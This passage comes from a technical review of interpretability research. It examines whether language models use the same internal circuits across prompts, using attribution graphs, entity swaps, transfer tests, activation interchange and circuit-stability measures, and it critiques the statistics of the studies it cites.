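The graphs for the Texas and California prompts share 148 of 265 distinct features, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Of the 29 shared features that changed groups between prompts, 15 moved from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento" and four from "Texas" to "California". Since these features are active on both prompts, they are probably less specific than their labels suggest. A feature labeled "say Austin" on one prompt might promote state capitals in general.

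Dallas and Oakland have an unusually high overlap. The mean across all 1,225 pairs of the study's 50 cities was 0.465. (The appendix describes this as overlap between phrasings, but the number of comparisons matches the number of city pairs.) Overlap fell from 0.54 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, where the model prepares different answers.

These prompts differ only in the city, so some of the overlap must come from their identical wording. Birardi and Paulo say features that stay in the same group usually represent function words and the task itself. Li and Subramani similarly found that features shared between name-completion prompts mostly represented the template. An overlap of 0.465 is therefore weak evidence that the model finds every capital the same way.

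### What the entity swaps show

The swaps are stronger evidence because they test how the feature groups affect the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo suppress the features for one subject and amplify those for another, without freezing attention. For example, Gemma normally names Indianapolis as the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. When they suppress the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplify those for Minnesota and its capital, the model answers Saint Paul.

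They did this for US capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. The paper reports 44,596 interventions, while the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596. The table shows how often the target answer appeared in the output. The fixed setting swaps all three kinds of group (for capitals, the city, the state and the capital) and always uses the same strength. The best setting is the most successful of seven combinations of groups for each pair, with the strength adjusted if necessary.

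| Domain | Pairs | Fixed setting | Best setting | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets had as many features in each layer as the labeled groups. The last column uses the most influential features in each graph, up to the labeled groups' total influence. Both controls also allowed the strength to vary. The labeled groups clearly did better in every domain except paintings, where only 56 pairs had the influence control and the difference could be due to chance. So the labels identify features that help determine the answer, and high influence alone doesn't explain the result.

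The 72.8% figure is weaker evidence of how reliably a swap works, because the researchers chose the best setting for each pair after seeing the outcome. The random controls had fewer attempts, three sets per pair instead of seven combinations, but this can't explain a gap of 72 percentage points. The scoring is also lenient, since the target can appear anywhere in the first ten or so tokens. The researchers call the success for one pair of paintings "a hit in name only".

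A successful swap doesn't always test the intermediate step, because amplifying "say Saint Paul" can produce "Saint Paul" whether or not the model normally reaches that answer through Minnesota. Swapping only the state group is the closest equivalent of replacing Texas with California. At the fixed strength, this produced the target capital for 24.1% of pairs. Swapping only the capital worked for 19.8%, only the city for 8.3%, and the state and capital together for 43.6%.

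The remaining failures don't show that the model uses a different mechanism, because a group may lack important features or the fixed intervention strength may be wrong. The default multiplied the target features by 20, but most of the swaps that succeeded after adjustment needed a multiplier near 2.4 or 6.9. Some capitals, including those of Nevada and Vermont, were also hard to produce as targets, probably because the model rarely predicts them even without an intervention.

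Removing the original answer was much easier than producing a new one. At the fixed setting, the labeled groups removed the original capital in 92.8% of cases, but random features did so in 83.4%. In the other three domains, random features removed the original answer more often than the labeled groups did. So if suppressing a feature removes the original answer on two prompts, that is only weak evidence that the prompts share a mechanism. A change to the specific answer expected from the swap is much better evidence.

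A human grouping was available only for the Dallas graph. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, the automatic groups redirected the answer to Austin for 40 states and the human groups for 38. The human groups needed only about 4 amplified features per swap, compared with 97 for the automatic groups. When the researchers shuffled the human labels among the same features, no swap worked.

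Each of the four domains uses only one sentence template. The swaps therefore show the effect of changing the subject within a template, but do not test whether the same groups would work if the sentence were reworded.

### Rewording the prompt

Few studies trace recall circuits separately for different phrasings and compare them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* made this kind of comparison in its rewording test and found that component overlap stayed above 45% throughout, but the task was rating sentences rather than recalling facts.

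Wu and Barez come closer with questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams on many subjects. When they traced astronomy questions directly, circuits needed about 26% of the model's edges to do better than random ones. When they instead chose the best of several candidate circuits, as they did for name completion, an average of 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question. The best candidate can again look good partly by chance. Answering a multiple-choice question also involves comparing options and choosing a letter, as well as recalling facts.

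*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrases of factual prompts to find circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. One task asks for a person's country of citizenship. The original template, "{name} was a citizen of", has variants such as "On legal documents, {name} was a citizen of" and "{name}, throughout life, was a citizen of". Another gives a capital and asks for its country, with prompts such as "According to encyclopedia sources, Ashgabat, the capital of".

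Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), needs no corrupted prompts to rank components. It computes how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, then averages these gradients over M phrasings of fact i:

ḡ_i = (1/M) Σ ∇_θ L(x_ij), for j = 1 to M

Here x_ij is phrasing j of the fact, L is the loss, and θ is the set of parameters. The study used 100 facts per task and five phrasings of each fact. SCA stacks the averaged gradients for each layer's attention heads, and separately for its MLP block, then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary. A unit, such as a head, ranks highly if it contributes a lot to these directions and if the gradients in its part of the layer point in similar directions for different facts.

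Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the circuits overlap before and after rewording. The nearest measure compares gradients:

ratio = mean distance between phrasings of one fact / mean distance between facts

In GPT-2 small, the ratio was 0.21 for capitals and 0.29 for citizenship, compared with 0.57 for name completion. Rewording a factual prompt therefore changed the gradients much less than changing the fact did. We would expect this if the phrasings share a circuit, but it could also happen because they share an answer. Different facts usually have different answers, which can produce different gradients even if the model uses the same mechanism for each.

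The rewordings are also mild. Every variant keeps the original prompt's last token, and the capital prompts all end with "the capital of". Much of the variation is extra words around the same core, so the result may not hold for a direct question or a different word order.

To compare SCA with patching methods, the researchers ranked the attention heads and replaced the highest-ranked ones with their activations from a corrupted prompt. With a better ranking, replacing fewer heads destroys the behavior. Within the first ten heads, SCA did better than three versions of edge attribution patching on capitals and about as well on citizenship. On a third task, recalling a person's profession, it needed more heads than the versions with integrated gradients. The test leaves out MLP blocks, which have a large role in the usual account of recall.

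Good performance on this test doesn't show that every phrasing uses the same circuit, because SCA averages the phrasings before it ranks anything. The researchers varied the number of paraphrases from 2 to 15 only for name completion, where it had little effect on the ranking.

They also found components that capitals and citizenship share. In Pythia-160M, they kept only the part of the residual stream that lies along directions linked to head 4 in layer 9. This raised the logit difference by 0.30 for capitals and 0.39 for citizenship, with no significant effect on the other ten tasks. The head may retrieve facts about countries in general, or it may only promote country names, since the answer in both tasks is a country.

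### When the wording changes the source of the answer

Rewording a prompt can have a larger effect when the model has two sources for its answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model answers Warsaw if it relies on memory and London if it relies on the context. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, and the main dataset had 47,299 prompts about 218 countries.

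The researchers kept the false statement and changed only the wording of the question, for instance to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or "Poland's capital is". In Qwen3-14B, the share of memorized answers differed by 95 percentage points between the original question and the "Of course" version. (The abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, but the results and conclusion give 95.) So a model can draw on different sources to answer two prompts that ask for the same fact.

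The text between the false statement and the question also affected how often models answered from the context. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of answers taken from the context from 29% to 93%. In some other models, unrelated text lowered this share, by up to 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 points in Ministral. A passage that elaborated on the false statement made all 31 models rely more on the context.

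This changes the model's route to the answer, unlike the change from Texas to California. The model either retrieves Warsaw from what it learned about Poland or copies London from the prompt. If the prompt's statement were true, both routes would give Warsaw, and the output would not show that the rewording had changed the source. Testing only prompts without a conflict could therefore make two phrasings look equivalent when the model would respond very differently to false information in each.

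Fouilhé and colleagues did not trace circuits, so they don't show which components cause the change. They projected the residual stream after each layer onto the vocabulary to see which answer it favored. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Two graphs could therefore look similar through the early layers and still lead to different sources, though the model may prepare the choice earlier in a form this method can't read.

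Comparing components in the later layers might not reveal the change either. Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work on the same kind of conflict, in which heads supporting the memorized answer and heads supporting the context could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly.

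## Testing sameness by transfer and by exchanging activations

Researchers can't tell from overlap alone whether two prompts share a mechanism, so they also intervene on the model. They can run the circuit from one set of prompts on another set (a transfer test) or move activations between prompts (an interchange intervention).

### Running one prompt's circuit on another

A transfer test between two sets of prompts, A and B, goes like this:

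1. Trace one circuit on A and another on B, using the same method and settings.
2. Run the model on new prompts from A with only A's circuit intact, filling in everything outside it with activations from corrupted prompts.
3. Run the same prompts with only B's circuit intact.
4. Repeat both runs on new prompts from B.

The four scores form a transfer matrix, with a row for each circuit and a column for each set of test prompts. Makou and colleagues made one for two versions of their copying task in Pythia-160M. In the standard version, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model must continue with the target. The short version leaves out the ten other words.

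| Circuit | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| From standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

In its simplest form, transfer efficiency is a circuit's accuracy on the other prompts divided by its accuracy on its own prompts. It is 97% for the short-prompt circuit and 96% for the standard one, although the two circuits have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.54. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both versions of the prompt.

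Comparing scores within each column shows that the standard-prompt circuit does better on both sets of prompts, by 12 points on standard prompts and 6 points on short ones. Transfer efficiency hides this difference because it compares scores across the two sets, and the full model scores higher on the standard prompts. Circuit size doesn't explain the difference, since the short-prompt circuit is slightly larger. It may lack some edges that help the model copy across the ten extra words in standard prompts.

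### Exchanging activations

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached. The researcher patches an activation from a source prompt into a base prompt, then checks whether the model gives the answer that a shared mechanism predicts. Interchange accuracy summarizes many such swaps:

interchange accuracy = swaps that give the predicted answer / all swaps

The prediction is most informative when it differs from the answers to both prompts. Suppose the base prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the source prompt asks for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. The normal answers are Austin and Los Angeles. If both prompts represent the state in the same way, copying only that representation from the source prompt into the base prompt should make the model answer Sacramento, because the base prompt still asks for a capital.

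Moving the finished answer would instead produce Los Angeles no matter how the model had worked out each answer, so that result would be poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The value of an interchange test as evidence depends heavily on which activation the researchers move and how late in the computation they move it.

### Copying rare and common words

In the largest transfer study of this kind, Makou and colleagues tested whether models copy rare and common words differently. They sorted lowercase words into four bands by frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands, drawing words in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they traced three circuits per condition on freshly generated data, for a total of 75.

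The four larger models copied at least 92.9% of the targets in every band. Pythia-70M copied only 30% to 67%, so its results are less reliable. In the usual checks, each circuit beat 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing its edges from the full model reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less.

Circuits for different bands had a Jaccard overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits for the same band overlapped by only 0.013 to 0.032 more, a small but statistically reliable difference. The incomplete overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms.

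To find out whether the differing edges mattered, the researchers started with the universal core, the edges that occur in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured the boost, meaning the rise in accuracy, on every band. Transfer efficiency has a second form here:

transfer efficiency = average boost on the other bands / boost on the edges' own band

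A value of 1 means that the added edges help every band equally. A value near 0 means that they help only their own.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Boost on own band | Boost on other bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96.4% |
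| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97.0% |

The added edges therefore helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. The percentages exaggerate the difference between models, though, because the boost on the edges' own band was 0.023 higher than on other bands in both the smallest and the largest model. The largest model's percentage is higher only because its total boost is about six times as large.

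The term "band-specific" may also be misleading. Makou and colleagues define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and they report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing to closing the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. But in this test, the boost on the edges' own band equals that whole gap in every model. The test therefore probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including many that several bands share. If so, the table still shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, but it is weaker evidence about edges unique to one band.

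Other results suggest that those unique edges are mostly noise. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three circuits for their band, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges in the universal core. The circuits were found with ACDC, and a different method, EAP-IG, ranked 59% to 84% of the unique edges too low to be included in a circuit of the same size.

The universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, often performed poorly on its own. It had 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. A looser core of edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. Requiring an edge to appear in every graph can therefore remove most of a working mechanism, because different circuits may include different versions of the same step.

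### Small and one-sided differences

The circuits still did slightly better on their own band, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, and this advantage was statistically reliable in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, which fills in activations from corrupted prompts. The advantage disappeared when they filled in zeros instead.

That explanation is not fully convincing. When activations were replaced with zeros, the three largest models could hardly copy anything, which left almost no accuracy to compare. When activations were replaced with their averages, the models worked better, and the advantage in those three models was 0.048 to 0.069. This was larger than in the original test but not statistically significant, so a small amount of real specialization is still possible.

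Transfer also worked better from rare words to common words than the other way around. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Part of this gap exists because rare words are harder. On their own bands, the circuits for rarer words averaged 82.9% and those for common words 90.7%. But on rare words, the circuits for common words still scored about 11 points lower than the circuits traced on rare words, while on common words, the circuits for rare words scored no lower than the circuits traced on common words.

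Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size. ACDC kept more edges for rare words, so those circuits also contain most of what the common words need. This is plausible, but it means an average efficiency of 97% can hide a substantial loss in one direction. Someone who tests a model on common words to predict its behavior on rare ones relies on the weaker direction.

For the same circuits, overlap was also a poor guide to transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet across the five models, a circuit from one sample was on average 99% to 102% as accurate on another sample's test prompts as on those from its own sample.

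### Why the unit of testing changes the score

All these scores come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the tracing method selected. Many studies use a more generous test, source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit.

Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D. One prompt's circuit contains only A→B, and another's contains only A→C. A source-level test keeps all three edges in both circuits, which makes them identical. If the first prompt depends on A→B, the second prompt's circuit will work on the first prompt, even though the tracing method didn't select A→B for the second.

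In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core reached 12% accuracy with only its own edges and about 97% when its components kept all their outgoing edges. In Pythia-70M, the same change raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. The larger model has many more unselected edges, which can carry information that the core's own edges do not.

Source-level scores can therefore suggest successful transfer between circuits that share components but connect them differently. They can also make an incomplete shared core look sufficient. They help test whether the right components are present, but they can't establish that two prompts use the same connections between them.

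### What the activation swaps add

Makou and colleagues also exchanged activations between bands in the full model, without using any of the circuits. For each pair of bands, they took 100 pairs of prompts and replaced the whole residual stream at the last token with its value from the source prompt. They then checked whether the model produced the source prompt's target word.

In the four larger models, interchange accuracy was at least 0.94 for every pair of different bands. Accuracy differed by at most 0.004 on average between swaps within a band and swaps between bands. Pythia-70M reached only 0.47, unsurprisingly, since it often failed to copy the word even without a swap.

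These numbers are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers made the swaps at the layer where they worked best, which was very late. In three of the five models it was the final layer. After that layer, the residual stream at the last token completely determines the model's output, so replacing it has to produce the model's answer to the source prompt, even if the model answers the two prompts by entirely different mechanisms. In the other two models, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, only two layers remained after the swap.

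A finer method, Boundless DAS, learns which directions of an activation to exchange instead of replacing all of it. It needed only 12 to 32 dimensions, or at most 6.3% of the residual stream. Makou and colleagues infer from this that information about word frequency occupies a small part of the stream. But they applied the method at the same late layers, so this result also gives little evidence about how the model found the word to copy.

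Swapping activations from earlier in the circuit would be more informative. Copying usually relies on previous token heads, whose outputs induction heads use to determine where to attend. A researcher could take such an output from a prompt with rare words, insert it while the model processes a prompt with common words, and check whether the induction head attends to the position the output predicts.

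The models settled on their answer 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% of the way through for common ones. Exchanging activations at the same middle layer could therefore fail because one computation is further along, even if both follow the same steps.

### Could the tests detect two different mechanisms?

A result of "no difference" means little if the method can't find differences, so Makou and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. Each prompt starts with a cue that tells the model which rule to use. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a fixed table memorized in training.

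Seven of ten models learned both rules. The researchers first checked whether the rules depended on different parts of the model. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. The researchers then ran the same tracing and transfer procedure on these six.

| Measure | Same rule | Different rules |
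|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 0.999 | −0.056 |

The first transfer score is a circuit's accuracy on another sample divided by its accuracy on its own sample. The second is the transfer efficiency of the edges specific to one rule. These edges slightly hurt performance under the other rule, so the tests can detect two mechanisms when the difference is this large. The overlap was 0.211, above the 0.141 that circuit size alone would produce, so separate mechanisms can share some edges.

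The control is an easy case, though, because it includes only models in which the two rules separated cleanly. The researchers excluded the seventh model because its memorized answers also depended on attention, but large language models may often have similarly mixed arrangements. The control doesn't show whether the procedure would detect two mechanisms that share most of their heads.

A second task, verb agreement, gave results similar to those for copying. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Across three bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Circuits did better on their own band by 0.002 to 0.019, but this difference was statistically reliable only in Pythia-410M. Edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy.

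The one-sided transfer did not recur for verb agreement. Circuits for rarer subjects were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common subjects to rare ones. This fits the explanation that circuit size caused the pattern in the copying task. The researchers did not repeat the activation swaps, so the evidence for verb agreement comes only from circuits.

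For the copying task, Makou and colleagues estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so they could have missed smaller effects. The estimate is approximate because it treats 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they come from only three rounds of sampling.

More importantly, these circuits don't distinguish token positions or features, so a transferred edge works at every position and with any feature. High transfer is good evidence that the same connections are enough for both sets of prompts, but it doesn't show that those connections carry the same information in both.

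### Several circuits for one network

The copying results raise a more basic problem, called non-identifiability. If several circuits reproduce the same behavior, it may be impossible to say which one is the mechanism.

Two circuits can be interchangeable even if they have no edges in common. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, A and B, and should output 1 only when both are 1. Two hidden units, h1 and h2, each compute "A and B", and the output is 1 if either unit is on. A circuit through h1 alone gives the correct output on every input, and so does a circuit through h2 alone, so either can replace the other. Their Jaccard overlap is 0 because they share no edges.

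Even a single circuit can have several explanations. The unit h1 is on when A and B are both 1, so we could describe it as checking that both are on, or as adding them and checking for a sum of 2. These descriptions agree on every possible input, so we can't choose between them from the unit's behavior.

Makou and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Méloux and others that showed this systematically in small networks trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only true or false. This is a different paper from the same group's study of sampling noise. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found multiple error-free circuits, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched one network under causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

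This is a proof of principle and doesn't show how common the problem is in language models. The 75 circuits suggest that at least part of the problem occurs there too, but it's hard to tell whether Pythia contains several independent routes for copying, each able to work alone, or one route with many small contributions, of which ACDC keeps a slightly different selection each time. Makou and colleagues say their evidence supports non-unique circuits but can't confirm independent routes. Testing that would require ablating several of the circuits in the full model and checking whether the others take over.

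Sun and Toneva compare the representations of whole models, which avoids having to choose between circuits. They count two models as using equivalent mechanisms if a test can't reliably tell their representations apart across many small changes to the models. On the name-completion task, the GPT-2 models formed one group and the Pythia models another, which fits earlier findings from circuits. In GPT-2, some next-word predictions also aligned with the simpler task of labeling parts of speech.

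Conversely, the same components don't always run the same computation. The name-completion experiments showed that a single head in GPT-2 small can receive different signals when the names change order, and a transfer test could easily miss this. Makou and colleagues also cite Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who found that models can produce similar-looking repetition, a behavior close to copying, through qualitatively different internal computations.

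### Do different templates activate different circuits?

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that different sentence templates activate different circuits. This is compatible with the copying study, because Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the layout fixed, so the model could follow the same steps every time. A new template can require different steps, as the earlier sentences about senators and teachers did. A model that uses one mechanism for both rare and common words may therefore still use different mechanisms for different sentence structures.

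However, the main evidence for separate template circuits is low overlap, and the copying study shows that overlap can be low even when transfer is high. Within each model, the two were almost uncorrelated. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* suggests using the similarity of template circuits as a rough guide to how confident we should be that an intervention will work. The copying results are evidence against relying on this guide, at least when circuits differ because of small differences in edge scores.

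The paper's transfer test is more relevant than overlap to whether the model reuses a mechanism. As described earlier, GPT-2 small switched to the wrong verb form on "The teachers the parent" when it used the circuit from the sentence about senators. The paper concludes that the borrowed circuit pushed the model toward the wrong form, but the switch could have been caused by the corrupted activations outside the circuit alone.

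The verb-agreement experiments by Makou and colleagues support this simpler explanation. Random circuits in the Pythia models chose the right verb form at most 0.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of the same kind of corrupted activations.

The published comparison gives scores for the clean prompt and the two circuits but not for the corrupted prompt, so we can't tell whether the borrowed circuit did nothing or made things worse. If the corrupted prompt's score were also about −0.22, the circuit did nothing; if it were much lower, the circuit helped a little; and if it were higher, the circuit made things worse. The comparison also covers only one pair of prompts and doesn't compare two prompts from the same template. The circuit did fail to transfer, but we can't tell whether the cause was the template or the noise in tracing a single prompt.

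A decisive experiment would combine the two tests across many templates. For each template, researchers would trace several circuits on separate samples and align the token positions by role. They would then test every circuit on every template, keeping only that circuit's edges. When a circuit is tested on a different template, its score should be compared with those of two other circuits on the same prompts. A circuit traced on another sample of the test template gives the ceiling, and an equally large circuit from an unrelated task gives the floor. Researchers should also test the edges that most templates share, since these might work where individual circuits fail.

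To test sameness by exchanging activations, researchers could take the activation that marks a subject as plural in one template and insert it into a singular-subject prompt from another template, before the model has chosen a verb. If the templates share a mechanism, the verb should become plural about as often as it does for swaps within one template.

| | Swaps work across templates | Swaps fail across templates |
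|---|---|---|
| **Circuits transfer** | One mechanism is likely | The same edges may carry different signals |
| **Circuits don't transfer** | Different routes may carry the same information | Separate mechanisms are likely |

The researchers could then remove the parts of the full model that only one template's circuit uses. If the two templates rely on separate mechanisms, this should hurt the model's performance on that template but not on the other. Palit, Draye and colleagues used this kind of test on attribution graphs in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), although they compared two graphs for the same prompt. One graph explained the model's next token, and the other explained the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the model's activations.

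In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and hardly changed the probe's score. The effects were less distinct for truthfulness. Removing the features found only in the truthfulness graph also changed the next token in 25% of cases in Gemma, and in Llama-3.2-1B it barely changed the probe's score.

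Comparing templates would be harder because both graphs would lead to the same kind of answer. If each route can produce that answer alone, removing either one may change nothing, since the other might take over. Researchers would therefore also need to restore each circuit's activations in a corrupted run, which should bring back the right verb if that circuit can produce it alone.

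## Whether shared structure predicts consistent behavior

Transfer tests and activation swaps take a lot of work, so it would be useful if graph similarity alone predicted how a model will behave. Researchers have checked whether answers are more accurate or consistent for models, tasks or prompts with more similar graphs.

Whether graph similarity predicts success depends on whether researchers compare languages or individual problems. In a hypothetical example, a model's graphs for English problems have an average similarity of 0.8 to its graphs for a familiar set, and the model solves 90% of the English problems. For Italian problems, the average similarity is 0.3 and the model solves 40%. Similarity then ranks the two languages correctly. But if similarity is no higher for the Italian problems the model solves than for those it fails, it doesn't help predict which Italian problems the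 model will fail.

A warning should also add information beyond what is available from signals that are easier to compute, especially the model's confidence. One measure of confidence is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when one token gets nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

### Ranking whole models

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether circuit similarity predicts out-of-distribution accuracy, or accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. They trained 48 image classifiers, combining four architectures, four training methods and three regularization settings. They used the PACS dataset, which shows seven classes of object in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and trained each classifier on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth. They predicted accuracy on the fourth style with their circuit alignment score, which uses graph kernels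 to compare circuits within and between classes.

The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy on the unfamiliar style. Office-Home has 65 classes and DomainNet has 345.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on familiar styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Output entropy on the unfamiliar style | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
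| Similarity of activations (CKA) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The alignment score did better than the simpler predictors, and it can be computed without images in the unfamiliar style, which output entropy on that style requires. But its advantage depends on the kernel. Treelet kernels gave correlations of about 0.89, 0.81 and 0.79, while random-walk kernels gave 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64, only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the correlations for accuracy on familiar styles. The practical gain can also be modest. To be sure of including the best classifier for cartoons, a researcher would have to test the top five by alignment score, compared with the top seven by accuracy on familiar styles.

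Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes more reliable with more styles. The probability of putting two classifiers in the wrong order is at most

σ² / (M · m²)

Here M is the number of styles sampled, m is the true difference between the classifiers' average alignment scores, and σ² is how much that difference varies between styles. The proof covers only the order of the alignment scores. The researchers assume that a higher score goes with higher accuracy, and they support this assumption with the correlations above.

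These results concern whole image classifiers, not language models or individual inputs. The researchers warn that a high score is not evidence that any individual prediction is correct.

### Comparing parts of a task

Sun compares circuits within one language model. A task is a probability distribution over inputs and their right answers, and a partition S divides it into subtasks, for example by the number of digits in an addition problem. Each subtask s has a soft circuit c_s, made up of the scores of all the edges, and K is the rank correlation between two soft circuits. A model is ε-circuit stable if

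min E[K(c_s, c_s′)] > ε

E is the average over two subtasks drawn independently, with common subtasks more likely to be drawn. The minimum is over all the partitions the researcher considers, so a model that is consistent across digit counts can still fail the definition if its circuits change when a problem requires carrying.

Scores from partitions with different numbers of subtasks are hard to compare, because the two independent draws in the definition can pick the same subtask, whose correlation with itself is 1. If the circuits for different subtasks are uncorrelated, the average is still 0.5 for two equally common subtasks but 0.1 for ten.

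The first case study examines length and compositional generalization, using the 64 kinds of addition problem whose circuits in Gemma-2-2B fell into about five groups. Sun measured accuracy on 1,000 problems of each kind. Two of the groups differed in which number was longer, and swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, even though it doesn't change the sum. Accuracy declined smoothly within groups but dropped steeply between some neighboring kinds in different groups, such as six digits plus six and six digits plus seven. Sun takes this as a sign that the model doesn't build long additions out of shorter ones.

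Longer numbers are usually harder, so digit counts alone might predict part of this pattern. To explain why reversing the numbers matters, a predictor would also have to take their order into account.

In the second case study, on structural generalization, the model phi-1.5 had to evaluate logical expressions. Parentheses make no difference in an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, so "not (not True)" means the same as "not not True". Yet phi-1.5 used reliably different circuits with and without parentheses. Adding them lowered accuracy by 40% and tended to reverse the model's answer.

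In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. "Not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits with and without parentheses differed here too, but accuracy stayed fairly stable. So the model failed in one case and succeeded in the other, although its circuits differed in both. Sun argues that a good model should change its procedure only when the parentheses can change the answer. This is reasonable, but it means a researcher must already know which prompts call for the same procedure before treating low similarity between circuits as a warning.

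In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Sun divided the statements into five random groups and compared the groups' circuits. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised both accuracy and circuit stability, but this doesn't show that stability caused the higher accuracy. Because the groups were random, they contained the same kinds of statements, so the comparison mostly measures how much the circuits vary by chance, as Sun partly acknowledges.

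All three case studies make predictions about groups of prompts, and none compares circuit stability with output confidence.

### Predicting individual answers

The best evidence about individual prompts comes from de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, 36% for English, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian.

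For each format, they scored the MLP neurons at the last token with a gradient-based estimate of patching and kept the top 1% as the circuit. They made the corrupted prompt by swapping plus and minus signs. The scores estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's preference for its own answer to the original problem over its own answer to the corrupted one, so the method works even when both answers are wrong.

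The Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005. The formats rank in the same order by overlap as by accuracy, but three formats are too few to separate the effect of overlap from other causes, such as the amount of training text in each language.

Across the 13 models, overlap correlated with accuracy at 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 for Italian was not statistically significant. Models that are stronger overall might have both higher overlap and higher accuracy, so these correlations don't show that overlap causes higher accuracy.

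To predict individual answers, the researchers added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons on each problem. This sum is the problem's loading on the circuit. They scaled the model's preference to run from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the original, so a loading of 0.4 means that the digit circuit accounts for an estimated 40% of the preference.

Problems that a model solved usually had a higher loading. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 for English, 0.32 for Spanish and 0.29 for Italian. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation. When the researchers patched the neurons instead of estimating their effects, the correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language.

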